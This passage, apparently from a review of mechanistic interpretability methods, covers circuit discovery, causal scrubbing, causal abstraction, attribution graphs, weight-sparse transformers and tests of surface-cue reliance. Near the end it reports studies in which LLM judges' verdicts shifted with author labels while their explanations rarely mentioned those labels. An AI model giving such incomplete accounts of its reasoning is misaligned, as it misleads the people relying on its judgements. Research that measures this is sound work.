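A faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. When Rai, Geva and Yao ran circuit discovery on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as the separate circuits. A researcher could not tell from those scores that the dataset contained two tasks.

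Structural overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found an even more misleading overlap. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short logic proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.67. But many heads were tied, and the code broke ties by list order, which tended to select the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the index fell to 0.03.

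Chance can also produce high overlap. Repeated extraction from the same model gave an overlap index of 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections, but for the sparse model, random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77.

### Does the circuit belong to the task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity with five language models and six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components. A task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of its prompts. They then zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

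Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that the model loses on task A when they ablate the circuit for task B. The specificity gap for task A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

It is zero if the other five circuits matter as much to task A, on average, as its own circuit does. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with single MLP neurons as the units, and with a second discovery method, RelP, which also estimates the effects of patching.

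| Units | Method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs hardly change from prompt to prompt, but they are barely specific to their tasks. Circuits of neurons are much more specific, except on IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy. However, few neurons recur between prompts. SAE latents, which Li and Subramani tried in one model, behaved much like neurons.

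Much of the overlap consists of MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. Removing several whole MLPs may ruin a model for almost any task, and once accuracy is as low as it can go, removing one circuit can't do more damage than removing another. The measured gap between circuits could therefore be smaller than the real one, although Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. The result doesn't transfer directly to the 26 IOI heads, because Wang and colleagues excluded MLPs from their circuit.

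The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

A circuit can have low specificity and still be correct, since a complete list of the components that the model needs for IOI has to include the ones it needs for everything. But low specificity is a problem for a developer who wants to edit one behaviour without harming others. It also weakens the common inference that tasks with overlapping circuits share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that IOI shares 78% of its heads in GPT-2 medium with a task about the colours of objects, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Unrelated tasks can overlap heavily too, so such a figure means little without an unrelated task for comparison.

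Some circuits do contain parts specific to their task. Sheng and Fu ablated components that were in the circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on the multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed above 99%. They tested only one training seed.

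### Two statistical certificates

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a stability guarantee for any discovery method. They delete random examples from the dataset, run the method on the rest, and repeat this many times. They include a component in the circuit if more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs include it, and exclude it if more than a fraction $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise, they leave it undecided.

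To see where the guarantee comes from, let $p$ be the probability of deleting each example, and suppose someone changes $r$ examples in the dataset. With probability $p^r$ a run deletes all of them, and the change makes no difference to that run. The share of votes can therefore move by at most $1 - p^r$. A share above $\tau$ remains a majority if

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad r \leq \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

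With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.9$, the guarantee covers any combination of up to $r = 4$ additions, deletions or substitutions, but each run uses only about a tenth of the data.

The published theorem is slightly too strong. It states that a component in the circuit will stay in after up to $r$ edits, but the formula guarantees only that the component will keep a majority of the votes. With a dataset of 22 examples, a component that the method includes whenever at least one example is left gets $1 - 0.9^{22}$, or 90.2%, of the votes, so it is in the circuit. If we remove one example, its share falls to $1 - 0.9^{21}$, or 89.1%, and the procedure abstains even though the component still has a majority.

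On language tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were at least as accurate. For image models, Anani and colleagues report up to 56% higher accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. The figure was 91% in an earlier summary of *Certified Circuits*, from February 2026.

A certificate of stability does not show whether the circuit is right. A method that ignores its data and always returns the same circuit would get the best possible certificate. Redundancy can instead make the certified circuit omit useful heads. If heads A and B can each perform the same function and the method keeps one of them at random, each gets about half the votes, and the certified circuit contains neither.

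Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals instead with the uncertainty in a circuit's score. Researchers often watch a score as an experiment runs and stop when it looks good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_n$ for which

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \geq 1 - \delta$$

where $\theta$ is the true average score and $\delta$ is the permitted risk of error. Researchers can check the interval after every prompt and stop whenever they like. If they test many circuits and report the best, they still need to correct for that, for example by dividing $\delta$ by the number of circuits.

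For IOI, Asiaee restored a circuit's heads to their clean values in a corrupted run and measured how much of the logit difference this recovered. Asiaee needed 102 samples to certify with 95% confidence that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the difference on average, and 110 to certify the same for a circuit of just three name movers.

The certificate doesn't show which of the two circuits better describes the model. Restoring the name movers brings back "Mary" without testing the steps before them. The score is also capped at 100%, which hides circuits that overshoot.

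The result also depends on the interventions. One simplified version of an image classifier scored 0.99 when Asiaee gave each unit a 10% chance of being swapped, and 0.69 when the chance was 50%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method can reliably measure a chosen score but can't show that the circuit is the model's real mechanism.

### What to compare a circuit with

Different claims about a circuit need different comparisons.

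| Claim | Comparison |
| --- | --- |
| These components matter for the task | Ablate many random sets of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs, and test on new prompts |
| Another run would find the same circuit | Repeat the discovery on resampled data and with new random seeds, and report the overlap next to that of random circuits of the same size |
| The circuit covers the whole task | Test it on sentence structures that the discovery data did not contain |
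| Two kinds of input use different mechanisms | Test each circuit on the other kind of input, and check that the method detects a known difference |
| The circuit is specific to the task | Ablate the circuits of unrelated tasks too |
| No other circuit would do | Search for a rival with a penalty on overlap |

The third comparison requires templates that weren't used to find the circuit, not just new names in the same templates. For example, a researcher could run the discovery on ten of the 15 IOI templates and test on the other five.

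Matched random sets are not always available. In Li and Subramani's study, the EAP-IG circuits for Gemma 2 2B have about 20 or more components, almost all of them MLPs. The model has only 26 MLPs, so the components outside a circuit can't form a set of the same size and mix. In such cases a researcher needs a smaller circuit or smaller units.

The number of runs needed depends on the purpose. Three runs per condition were enough for Bayat Makou and colleagues to see that circuits differ, but estimating how often a particular edge appears takes many more. Méloux and colleagues, for example, used 100 resampled datasets. These runs all examine the same trained model, so a claim about how transformers in general learn to do IOI would also require several models trained from different seeds.

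## Testing the stated algorithm, not only the parts list

Two researchers can agree that the S-inhibition heads belong to the IOI circuit but disagree about whether those heads pass on the repeated name, "John", or its position as the first of the two names. Both accounts give a working algorithm, because avoiding "John" and avoiding the first name both lead to "Mary". Ablating the heads can't show which account is right, since both researchers would ablate the same heads and see the same damage. They need a test that depends on what each part is supposed to compute.

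### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a graph and matches each step to a part of the model. Two prompts are equivalent at a step if the algorithm computes the same value there for both. If the algorithm is right, we can take the matching part's activation from one prompt and insert it into a run on the other without hurting the model's performance.

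For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the table shows two other prompts that could supply the output of the S-inhibition heads.

| Source of the new activation | Repeated name | Position | Which account allows the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | John | second | name |
| "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Gary gave a drink to" | Gary | first | position |

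Suppose the heads really carry only the position. If we insert their output from the first source, the name movers learn that they should avoid the second name. In our prompt that is "Mary", so the model answers "John". If we use the second source, the message is still to avoid the first name, and the model answers "Mary". A swap that the name account allows has broken the model, so the name account is wrong. (GPT-2 small would give a messier result, because Wang and colleagues found only that the position matters *more* than the name.)

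To get a score, suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.1 after a harmful swap. Its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.11 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Under the position account, every allowed swap leaves the loss at 0.11. Under the name account, half of the allowed sources have "John" in the wrong position, so the average loss is 1.20. Redwood compares this with the loss when the right answers are shuffled at random, which here is also 1.20:

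$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The position account recovers 100% and the name account recovers 0%.

A full test makes many swaps at once. It starts at the output and draws a random prompt for each step that feeds into the output, choosing from prompts that are equivalent at that step. It then repeats this for each step's inputs, back to the start of the model. Parts that are irrelevant under the account get activations from random prompts. In one of Redwood's experiments, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

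The score means little unless we also know how specific the account is. An account that treats no two prompts as equivalent allows no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything.

### What the scores were, and what they mean

Redwood tested an explanation of how a small transformer decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. In this explanation, two heads check that the sequence starts with "(" and contains equal numbers of each parenthesis, while a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. Redwood measured the percentage of loss recovered, where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled answers. With a description of where the first two heads get their information added, the explanation recovered 88%. With a description of the third head's inputs instead, it recovered 84%, and with both, 72%. That 28% gap is large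 for a classifier with a normal loss of 0.0003.

They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. The account recovered only 35%. They raised this to 86% by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowing information through more pathways, and treating three earlier heads as special cases. Part of that gain may come from making a weaker claim, since each pathway the account allows rules out some swaps.

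It's hard to say how good 86% is. One of the post's authors commented months later that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these percentages, though a result like 95% would have made them sympathetic to calling an account basically correct. In another comment, an author says the team stopped working on interpretability partly because of the poor scores, and recommends judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. A reader worried that the test is too strict, which may be true for someone who wants a rough explanation, but not for someone who claims to know the whole algorithm.

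### How a false account can pass

An incomplete account of a circuit can look complete if the effects of the missing parts cancel. Suppose one mechanism adds 3 to the right answer's logit, an inhibitory head subtracts 1, and another component adds 1, for a total of 3. A researcher who has found only the first mechanism will scrub the other two, replacing their outputs with outputs from random prompts. If the replacements contribute nothing on average, the total stays at 3 and the account looks complete. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers in the IOI circuit as a real case where ignoring inhibition could make an account look better than it is.

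Scrubbing can also reduce noise. If two components add the same random error to a logit, either +1 or −1, their combined error is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. When each component gets its activation from a different random prompt, the errors cancel half the time and the variance falls to 2. If this noise normally hurts the model, reducing it improves the scrubbed model's performance, which can hide damage elsewhere.

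A third problem comes from the data. If the repeated name were always "John" when it came first and always "Mary" when it came second, the name account and the position account would allow exactly the same swaps. Redwood proposes addressing the first two problems by letting an adversary make the account more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If a researcher had left out the inhibitory head, the score would change when the adversary added it.

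### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing checks that the model still does well after swaps that should be harmless. The usual test in causal abstraction also makes swaps that should *change* the answer, and checks that it changes as predicted. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

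An interchange intervention uses a base prompt and a source prompt. Suppose the base is our usual prompt and the source is "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Nora gave a drink to". In the algorithm, we replace the value "first" with "second", so it now avoids the second name and answers "John". In the network, we replace the activation that is supposed to hold this value with its activation on the source. The network passes if it answers "John" too. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

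$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = H(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, and $b_i \leftarrow s_i$ means running base $b_i$ with the chosen value taken from source $s_i$.

The patching experiments by Makelov and colleagues used only pairs with opposite name orders. If half the pairs had the same order, patching a direction that has no effect would still score nearly 50%, because it would be counted as correct whenever the answer should stay the same. Researchers should therefore report results separately for pairs where the answer should change.

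The researcher also has to decide which activation might hold which value. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that a researcher who tests the wrong matches might miss real structure. DAS searches for the match instead, but the search could find structure that isn't there.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any mapping, however complicated, between the network's activations and the algorithm's values.

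A small case shows how. Suppose a network has to compute XOR of two bits, $a$ and $b$. Its first layer only copies them, and its second layer does all the work. A researcher wrongly claims that the first layer already holds the answer. To test this, they use the mapping

$$\phi(a, b) = (a \text{ XOR } b,\; b)$$

which we can always undo, since XORing the two entries gives back $a$.

1. The base is (0, 0), which maps to (0, 0).
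2. The source is (1, 0), which maps to (1, 0).
3. We replace the base's first entry with the source's, which gives (1, 0).
4. We undo the mapping, so the layer now holds $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.
5. The second layer computes 1, exactly as the false account predicts.

This works for every pair of inputs, so the false account has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. The mapping itself computed the XOR, but the result looks as if it was already in the layer.

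One reply is to allow only linear mappings, as most papers do. That rules out this example, because no single direction separates inputs with different XOR values. Sutter and colleagues trace the practice to the hypothesis that models encode features linearly, but causal abstraction doesn't require linear mappings. If some features are not linear, linear mappings will miss them. But we have no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be if we relax the restriction. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction results are meaningful only if we assume something about how models encode information.

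Distributed alignment search (DAS) is linear and still found a working direction in an MLP with random weights, so linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. A better safeguard is to run the same search on a random network and report how well it does.

### Four axioms for checking each step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, want to compare the algorithm with the network at every step, and not just at the output. They divide both into the same number of steps. A function $\alpha$ translates activations into the algorithm's values, such as "first" or "second", and a function $\gamma$ translates them back. They then require four things:

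| Axiom | What must agree |
| --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | The algorithm's values and the network's translated activations after the first $i$ steps |
| Component equivalence | The same, when the algorithm performs only step $i$ and starts from the network's own state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answers before and after the algorithm takes over the first $i$ steps |
| Component replaceability | The network's answers before and after the algorithm takes over only step $i$ |

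An account satisfies an axiom with error $\varepsilon$ if the two sides agree with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The prefix axioms are included because small errors can add up. Ten steps that each fail on 2% of inputs could together fail on 20%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a well-known explanation by Nanda and colleagues of a one-block transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. For example, it answers 7 for 100 + 20, because 120 is 113 + 7. According to the explanation, the model represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ as sines and cosines at five frequencies, $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It combines these with trigonometric identities and picks the answer $c$ that maximises

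$$\sum_{k} \cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big)$$

For 100 + 20 and $c = 7$, the expression in the inner brackets is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns. Every cosine is therefore 1, and the sum is 5, which is higher than for any other answer.

The explanation passed all four axioms with $\varepsilon = 0.000335$. There were no failures, and $\varepsilon$ is above zero only because it is the upper end of a confidence interval. Because the intermediate values are continuous, Palumbo and colleagues had to decide when two of them count as equal. For the second step, they counted values as equal if they had the same effect on everything afterwards. When they instead rounded to one decimal place, $\varepsilon$ rose to 1 on both equivalence axioms, meaning the values never matched. The perfect score is therefore strong evidence about the answers, but much weaker evidence that the model computes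 those cosines accurately. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of equality limits how well these two axioms can check the internal computation.

Their other example also shows that an explanation can give the right answers without matching the model's internals. They trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and (not $x_1$ or $x_2$)" can be true. On their account, the first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer respond to particular assignments of true and false to the variables that make the formula true. They described these neurons in two ways. In the simple version, each neuron switches on if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The detailed version uses a decision tree, which can also include assignments that make the neuron less active.

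| | Simple version | Decision trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Answers that change when the algorithm replaces the model up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple version describes the neurons less accurately but preserves the answers better, so a researcher who tested only the output would pick the less accurate description. The second row also depends on how $\gamma$ translates "active" back into a number. Palumbo and colleagues set active neurons to 2, well above their 0.5 cutoff for counting a neuron as active. Without this amplification, 13.5% of answers changed for the simple version and 24.9% for the decision trees.

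The axioms don't solve the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised. In the XOR network, let $\alpha$ compute $a$ XOR $b$ from the copied bits, and let $\gamma$ turn an answer $s$ back into the bits $(s, 0)$. The false account then satisfies all four axioms with no errors. For the modular-addition model, Palumbo and colleagues used linear maps, so their result relies on the same kind of restriction as before.

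### Learned features and the part they miss

These tests require named parts to compare with the algorithm. Another approach is to build circuits from SAE latents, which are easier to label than heads or neurons. SHIFT uses these sparse feature circuits to choose which latents to ablate.

A sparse feature circuit also includes the SAE's reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat{h}$, as a separate node, so the model still receives the full activation. But nobody knows what the error node contains.

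A researcher can measure how much the named latents explain by also ablating the error nodes. Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 3.5 with its error nodes and 1.5 without them. The whole circuit may be very faithful, but the latents alone account for only 43% of its logit difference. Removing errors at one layer also changes the inputs to every later SAE, so the missing 57% isn't necessarily a single hidden mechanism.

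A circuit can be too large for a person to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sparse feature circuits Marks and colleagues built needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic uses a related method. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts MLP outputs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

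If the transcoder captured everything the MLPs do, it could replace them. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in an 18-layer model, using a transcoder with 10 million latents. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To study a single prompt, researchers add the errors back and freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. The added errors guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the explanation. An attribution graph then shows how strongly each token, latent and error affects the others and the output.

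Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error, while the latent gets half its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error. The replacement score is the share of influence that we can trace all the way back to tokens, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score gives partial credit for each step. It takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors and averages these shares, weighted by how much each node influences the output:

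$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.67$$

For one representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Neither is a faithfulness score in the earlier sense, because neither is computed by running the model with parts removed.

The graphs are also too large to read, so researchers prune them. On another prompt, the default settings kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 236 nodes gave 0.87. The published diagrams are even smaller, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether those diagrams are sufficient to produce the behaviour.

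### Do the graphs describe the original model?

Interventions on the original model provide better evidence. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 shows one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that computes its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model output 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed 9 while the last digit became that of 9 + 9, which fits the idea of two separate paths. But when they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, the model output 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. They caution against reading too much into the particular digits.

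Across many pairs of latents, the graph's estimate of how strongly one latent affects the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first on the second. The local replacement model predicted the direction of changes fairly well one layer after an intervention, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect). Its predictions became much worse over several layers, especially of the size of changes.

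The individual case studies used less demanding tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents at once, kept the attention patterns frozen, and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm that a group of latents matters, but they leave most of the graph's detailed predictions untested.

Freezing attention also leaves some behaviour unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model outputs "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues found that in many cases this problem makes the graphs "essentially useless". Error nodes can be just as serious a problem. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the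 scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

Later work has partly addressed the attention problem. Gao and colleagues write that Kamath and colleagues made progress in 2025 by tracing which pairs of latents cause a head to attend to a token, but that the results are usually complicated because the computation is spread over many heads. Anthropic has released open-source tools for making the graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. Wider use makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't remove the errors or explain the frozen attention patterns.

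### Models trained to have simple circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method for explaining it. They trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron has few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" introduces 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for each task is the smallest set of nodes found that reaches a target loss when every other node is fixed at its average over the training data. The nodes are much finer than whole attention heads, and include single neurons and attention channels. Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data.

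The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance. Like the removal tests in GPT-2 small, this shows that the circuits contain something essential, but not that they are complete.

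Their best test of an algorithm concerns nested lists, where the model has to choose between "]" and "]]". One head measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether this average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. This account therefore predicts that the model will wrongly close a long nested list with "]" instead of "]]", and it did, even with nothing ablated. Extra open brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake, also as predicted.

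Predicting new mistakes is stronger evidence for an algorithm than reproducing old answers, but the bracket circuit is still incomplete. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. For example, the simplified circuit omits an attention layer that amplifies the nesting signal. Leaving it out is reasonable for explaining the idea, but someone editing the model would need to know about it.

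The circuits don't meet the standards of causal scrubbing, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. In some tasks, they couldn't swap activations that were supposed to mean the same thing without hurting performance. In early tests, replacing irrelevant activations with values from random text also hurt the circuits' performance much more than replacing them with averages. They defend using averages by arguing that this should usually make a circuit look worse, not better. They add that patching between two prompts with the same variable name would miss the part of a circuit that copies the name.

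### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to catch up with the most capable models. The method is therefore useful for ordinary models only if the two kinds of model have similar circuits. Ordinary models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists, which is some evidence of a shared algorithm but not proof, because two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

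To connect sparse and ordinary models directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary four-layer model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, predicting whether a line of code should end in a colon. These steering results show that the translated direction affects the ordinary model, but not that the ordinary model finds and copies the quotation mark the way the sparse model does. Gao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

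*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It reports that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, but that this was not true of the ordinary models used for comparison, including Pythia-70m.

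## What surface-cue reliance means and how it is tested

A surface cue is a property of the input that is irrelevant to the right answer for a given task, such as the length of an essay or the name of its author. A model relies on a surface cue when changing the cue changes the model's output while the task-relevant content stays fixed. For example, the sparse model that Gao and colleagues studied closed some lists wrongly when a comment above them contained extra open brackets, even though comments don't affect how a list should end.

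That is only a working definition, because researchers haven't agreed on one. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, say that an image classifier relies on a cue if removing the cue lowers the logit of the predicted class. This definition covers effects too small to change the prediction, but it applies equally to a bird's beak and the water behind the bird. The logit can also fall without the predicted class becoming less probable. For example, if removing the water lowers a two-class classifier's logits from 5 and 3 to 4 and 2, the probabilities stay the same.

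The working definition is causal, so several kinds of evidence are not enough to satisfy it. For example, a language model might judge which of two answers is better when each answer has a label stating who wrote it.

- A probe can read the label from the judge's activations. The judge may still ignore it, just as GPT-2 small ignores one direction in its layer 8 MLP that tracks name order.
- In the training data, answers by experts were usually better. That gives the judge a reason to learn to favour the label, but doesn't show that it did.
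- The verdict changes when someone edits the label, but also when someone adds a comma. The judge is then unstable in general, and the label may play no special part.
- The judge sides with the label when the label favours one answer and length favours the other. This shows which cue wins a conflict, but not how much either one affects ordinary verdicts.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version. Let $f$ be the model and $Z$ the property that shouldn't matter. $X(z)$ is the input that would have occurred if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. The model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, with probability 1,

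$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Suppose a model predicts star ratings from film reviews, and the film's genre shouldn't matter. If replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the prediction, the model seems to depend on genre.

A simple edit may not produce the counterfactual that the definition describes, though. In another of their examples, a model predicts how many people will find a product review helpful, and its prediction shouldn't depend on whether the review is positive. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes only the sentiment. But an enthusiastic customer may also write a longer, more detailed review, and readers may find the detail helpful. If the same customer had been in a worse mood, the review might have been shorter as well as less positive. A model that uses length can therefore pass the one-word test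 without satisfying the definition, and it isn't obvious that it should stop using length.

Nobody can observe both versions of a real review, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that researchers can check in ordinary data. The condition depends on how the data arise. If the label affects the text, as when someone who liked a film writes a kind review, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of $Z$ among reviews with the same true label $Y$ ($f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$). If the text affects the label, as when readers vote on a review, and $Z$ and $Y$ merely share a common cause, the predictions must be independent of $Z$ overall ($f(X) \perp Z$).

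Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose changing a review's genre would always reverse the model's prediction, with half the reviews at each true rating going from "good" to "bad" and half from "bad" to "good". The model would call half the reviews good in either genre, so its predictions would look independent of genre even though genre affects every one.

### When the cue is weak evidence

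Someone has to decide what $Z$ is. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge whether a dependence is "spurious" for a particular use. That judgement is hardest when the cue carries some information about the answer.

An expert's endorsement is a good example. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, begin some maths problems by telling the model what answer a Stanford professor thinks is right. Suppose the model has narrowed a problem down to two answers and gives A a 40% chance and B a 60% chance. The professor picks the right one of the two 80% of the time, and endorses A. The odds on A are now

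$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 2.7$$

which is a probability of 73%. A model that is supposed to give the most probable answer should switch from B to A. A model that is supposed to solve the problem by itself should not. The prompt and the change in output could be identical in the two cases, and only the task makes the endorsement irrelevant.

A researcher can settle whether a model is relying on endorsements as a surface cue by stating in the prompt that they are random. If the model still follows them, it is relying on a surface cue by any definition. Without that statement, the experiment shows that the endorsement affects the answer, but not that this is a fault.

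### Adding a cue: labels shown to LLM judges

Developers often use large language models (LLMs) to judge the output of other models. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether labels affect the verdicts. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories. In one condition, labels in sentences after each pair dated the first text to 2025 and the second to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

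GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the 100 ELI5 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42 when it had the 1950 label, a difference of 30 percentage points. On the stories, the difference was 16 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 16 points on ELI5 and 4 on the stories. Swapping the "expert" and "unknown source" labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer on ELI5 by 18 points. None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label.

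A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), covers six judges and adds labels for the author's age, education, gender and ethnicity. The largest effect was 74 points, when Qwen3-235B judged stories by "educated" and "uneducated" authors. The "Never" in the title is an overstatement, because 76% of the same model's explanations on ELI5 mentioned the education label.

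The ELI5 prompt asked which response was better, "considering correctness and clarity", and didn't tell the judge to disregard the labels. An explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, so some of the effect on ELI5 could come from the judge sensibly treating the date as weak evidence of quality, though this justification is weaker for short stories.

The two papers define their main measure, the verdict shift rate, as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but their tables report the difference between two selection rates. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it was labelled new and in 42% when it was labelled old. Let $a$ be the percentage of pairs in which it chose the first answer only when that answer was labelled new, and $b$ the percentage in which it did so only when that answer was labelled old. The published figure is $a - b = 30$, while the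 share of flips is $a + b$. The two rates allow $b$ to be anything from 0 to 28, so between 30% and 86% of the verdicts flipped.

This matters most when the published figure is small. Gender labels changed the selection rates by between −6 and +4 points, and Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to the labels. But a judge could favour women's answers on some questions and men's on others, and these effects would cancel out in the overall rate.

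### Why a neutral edit is needed

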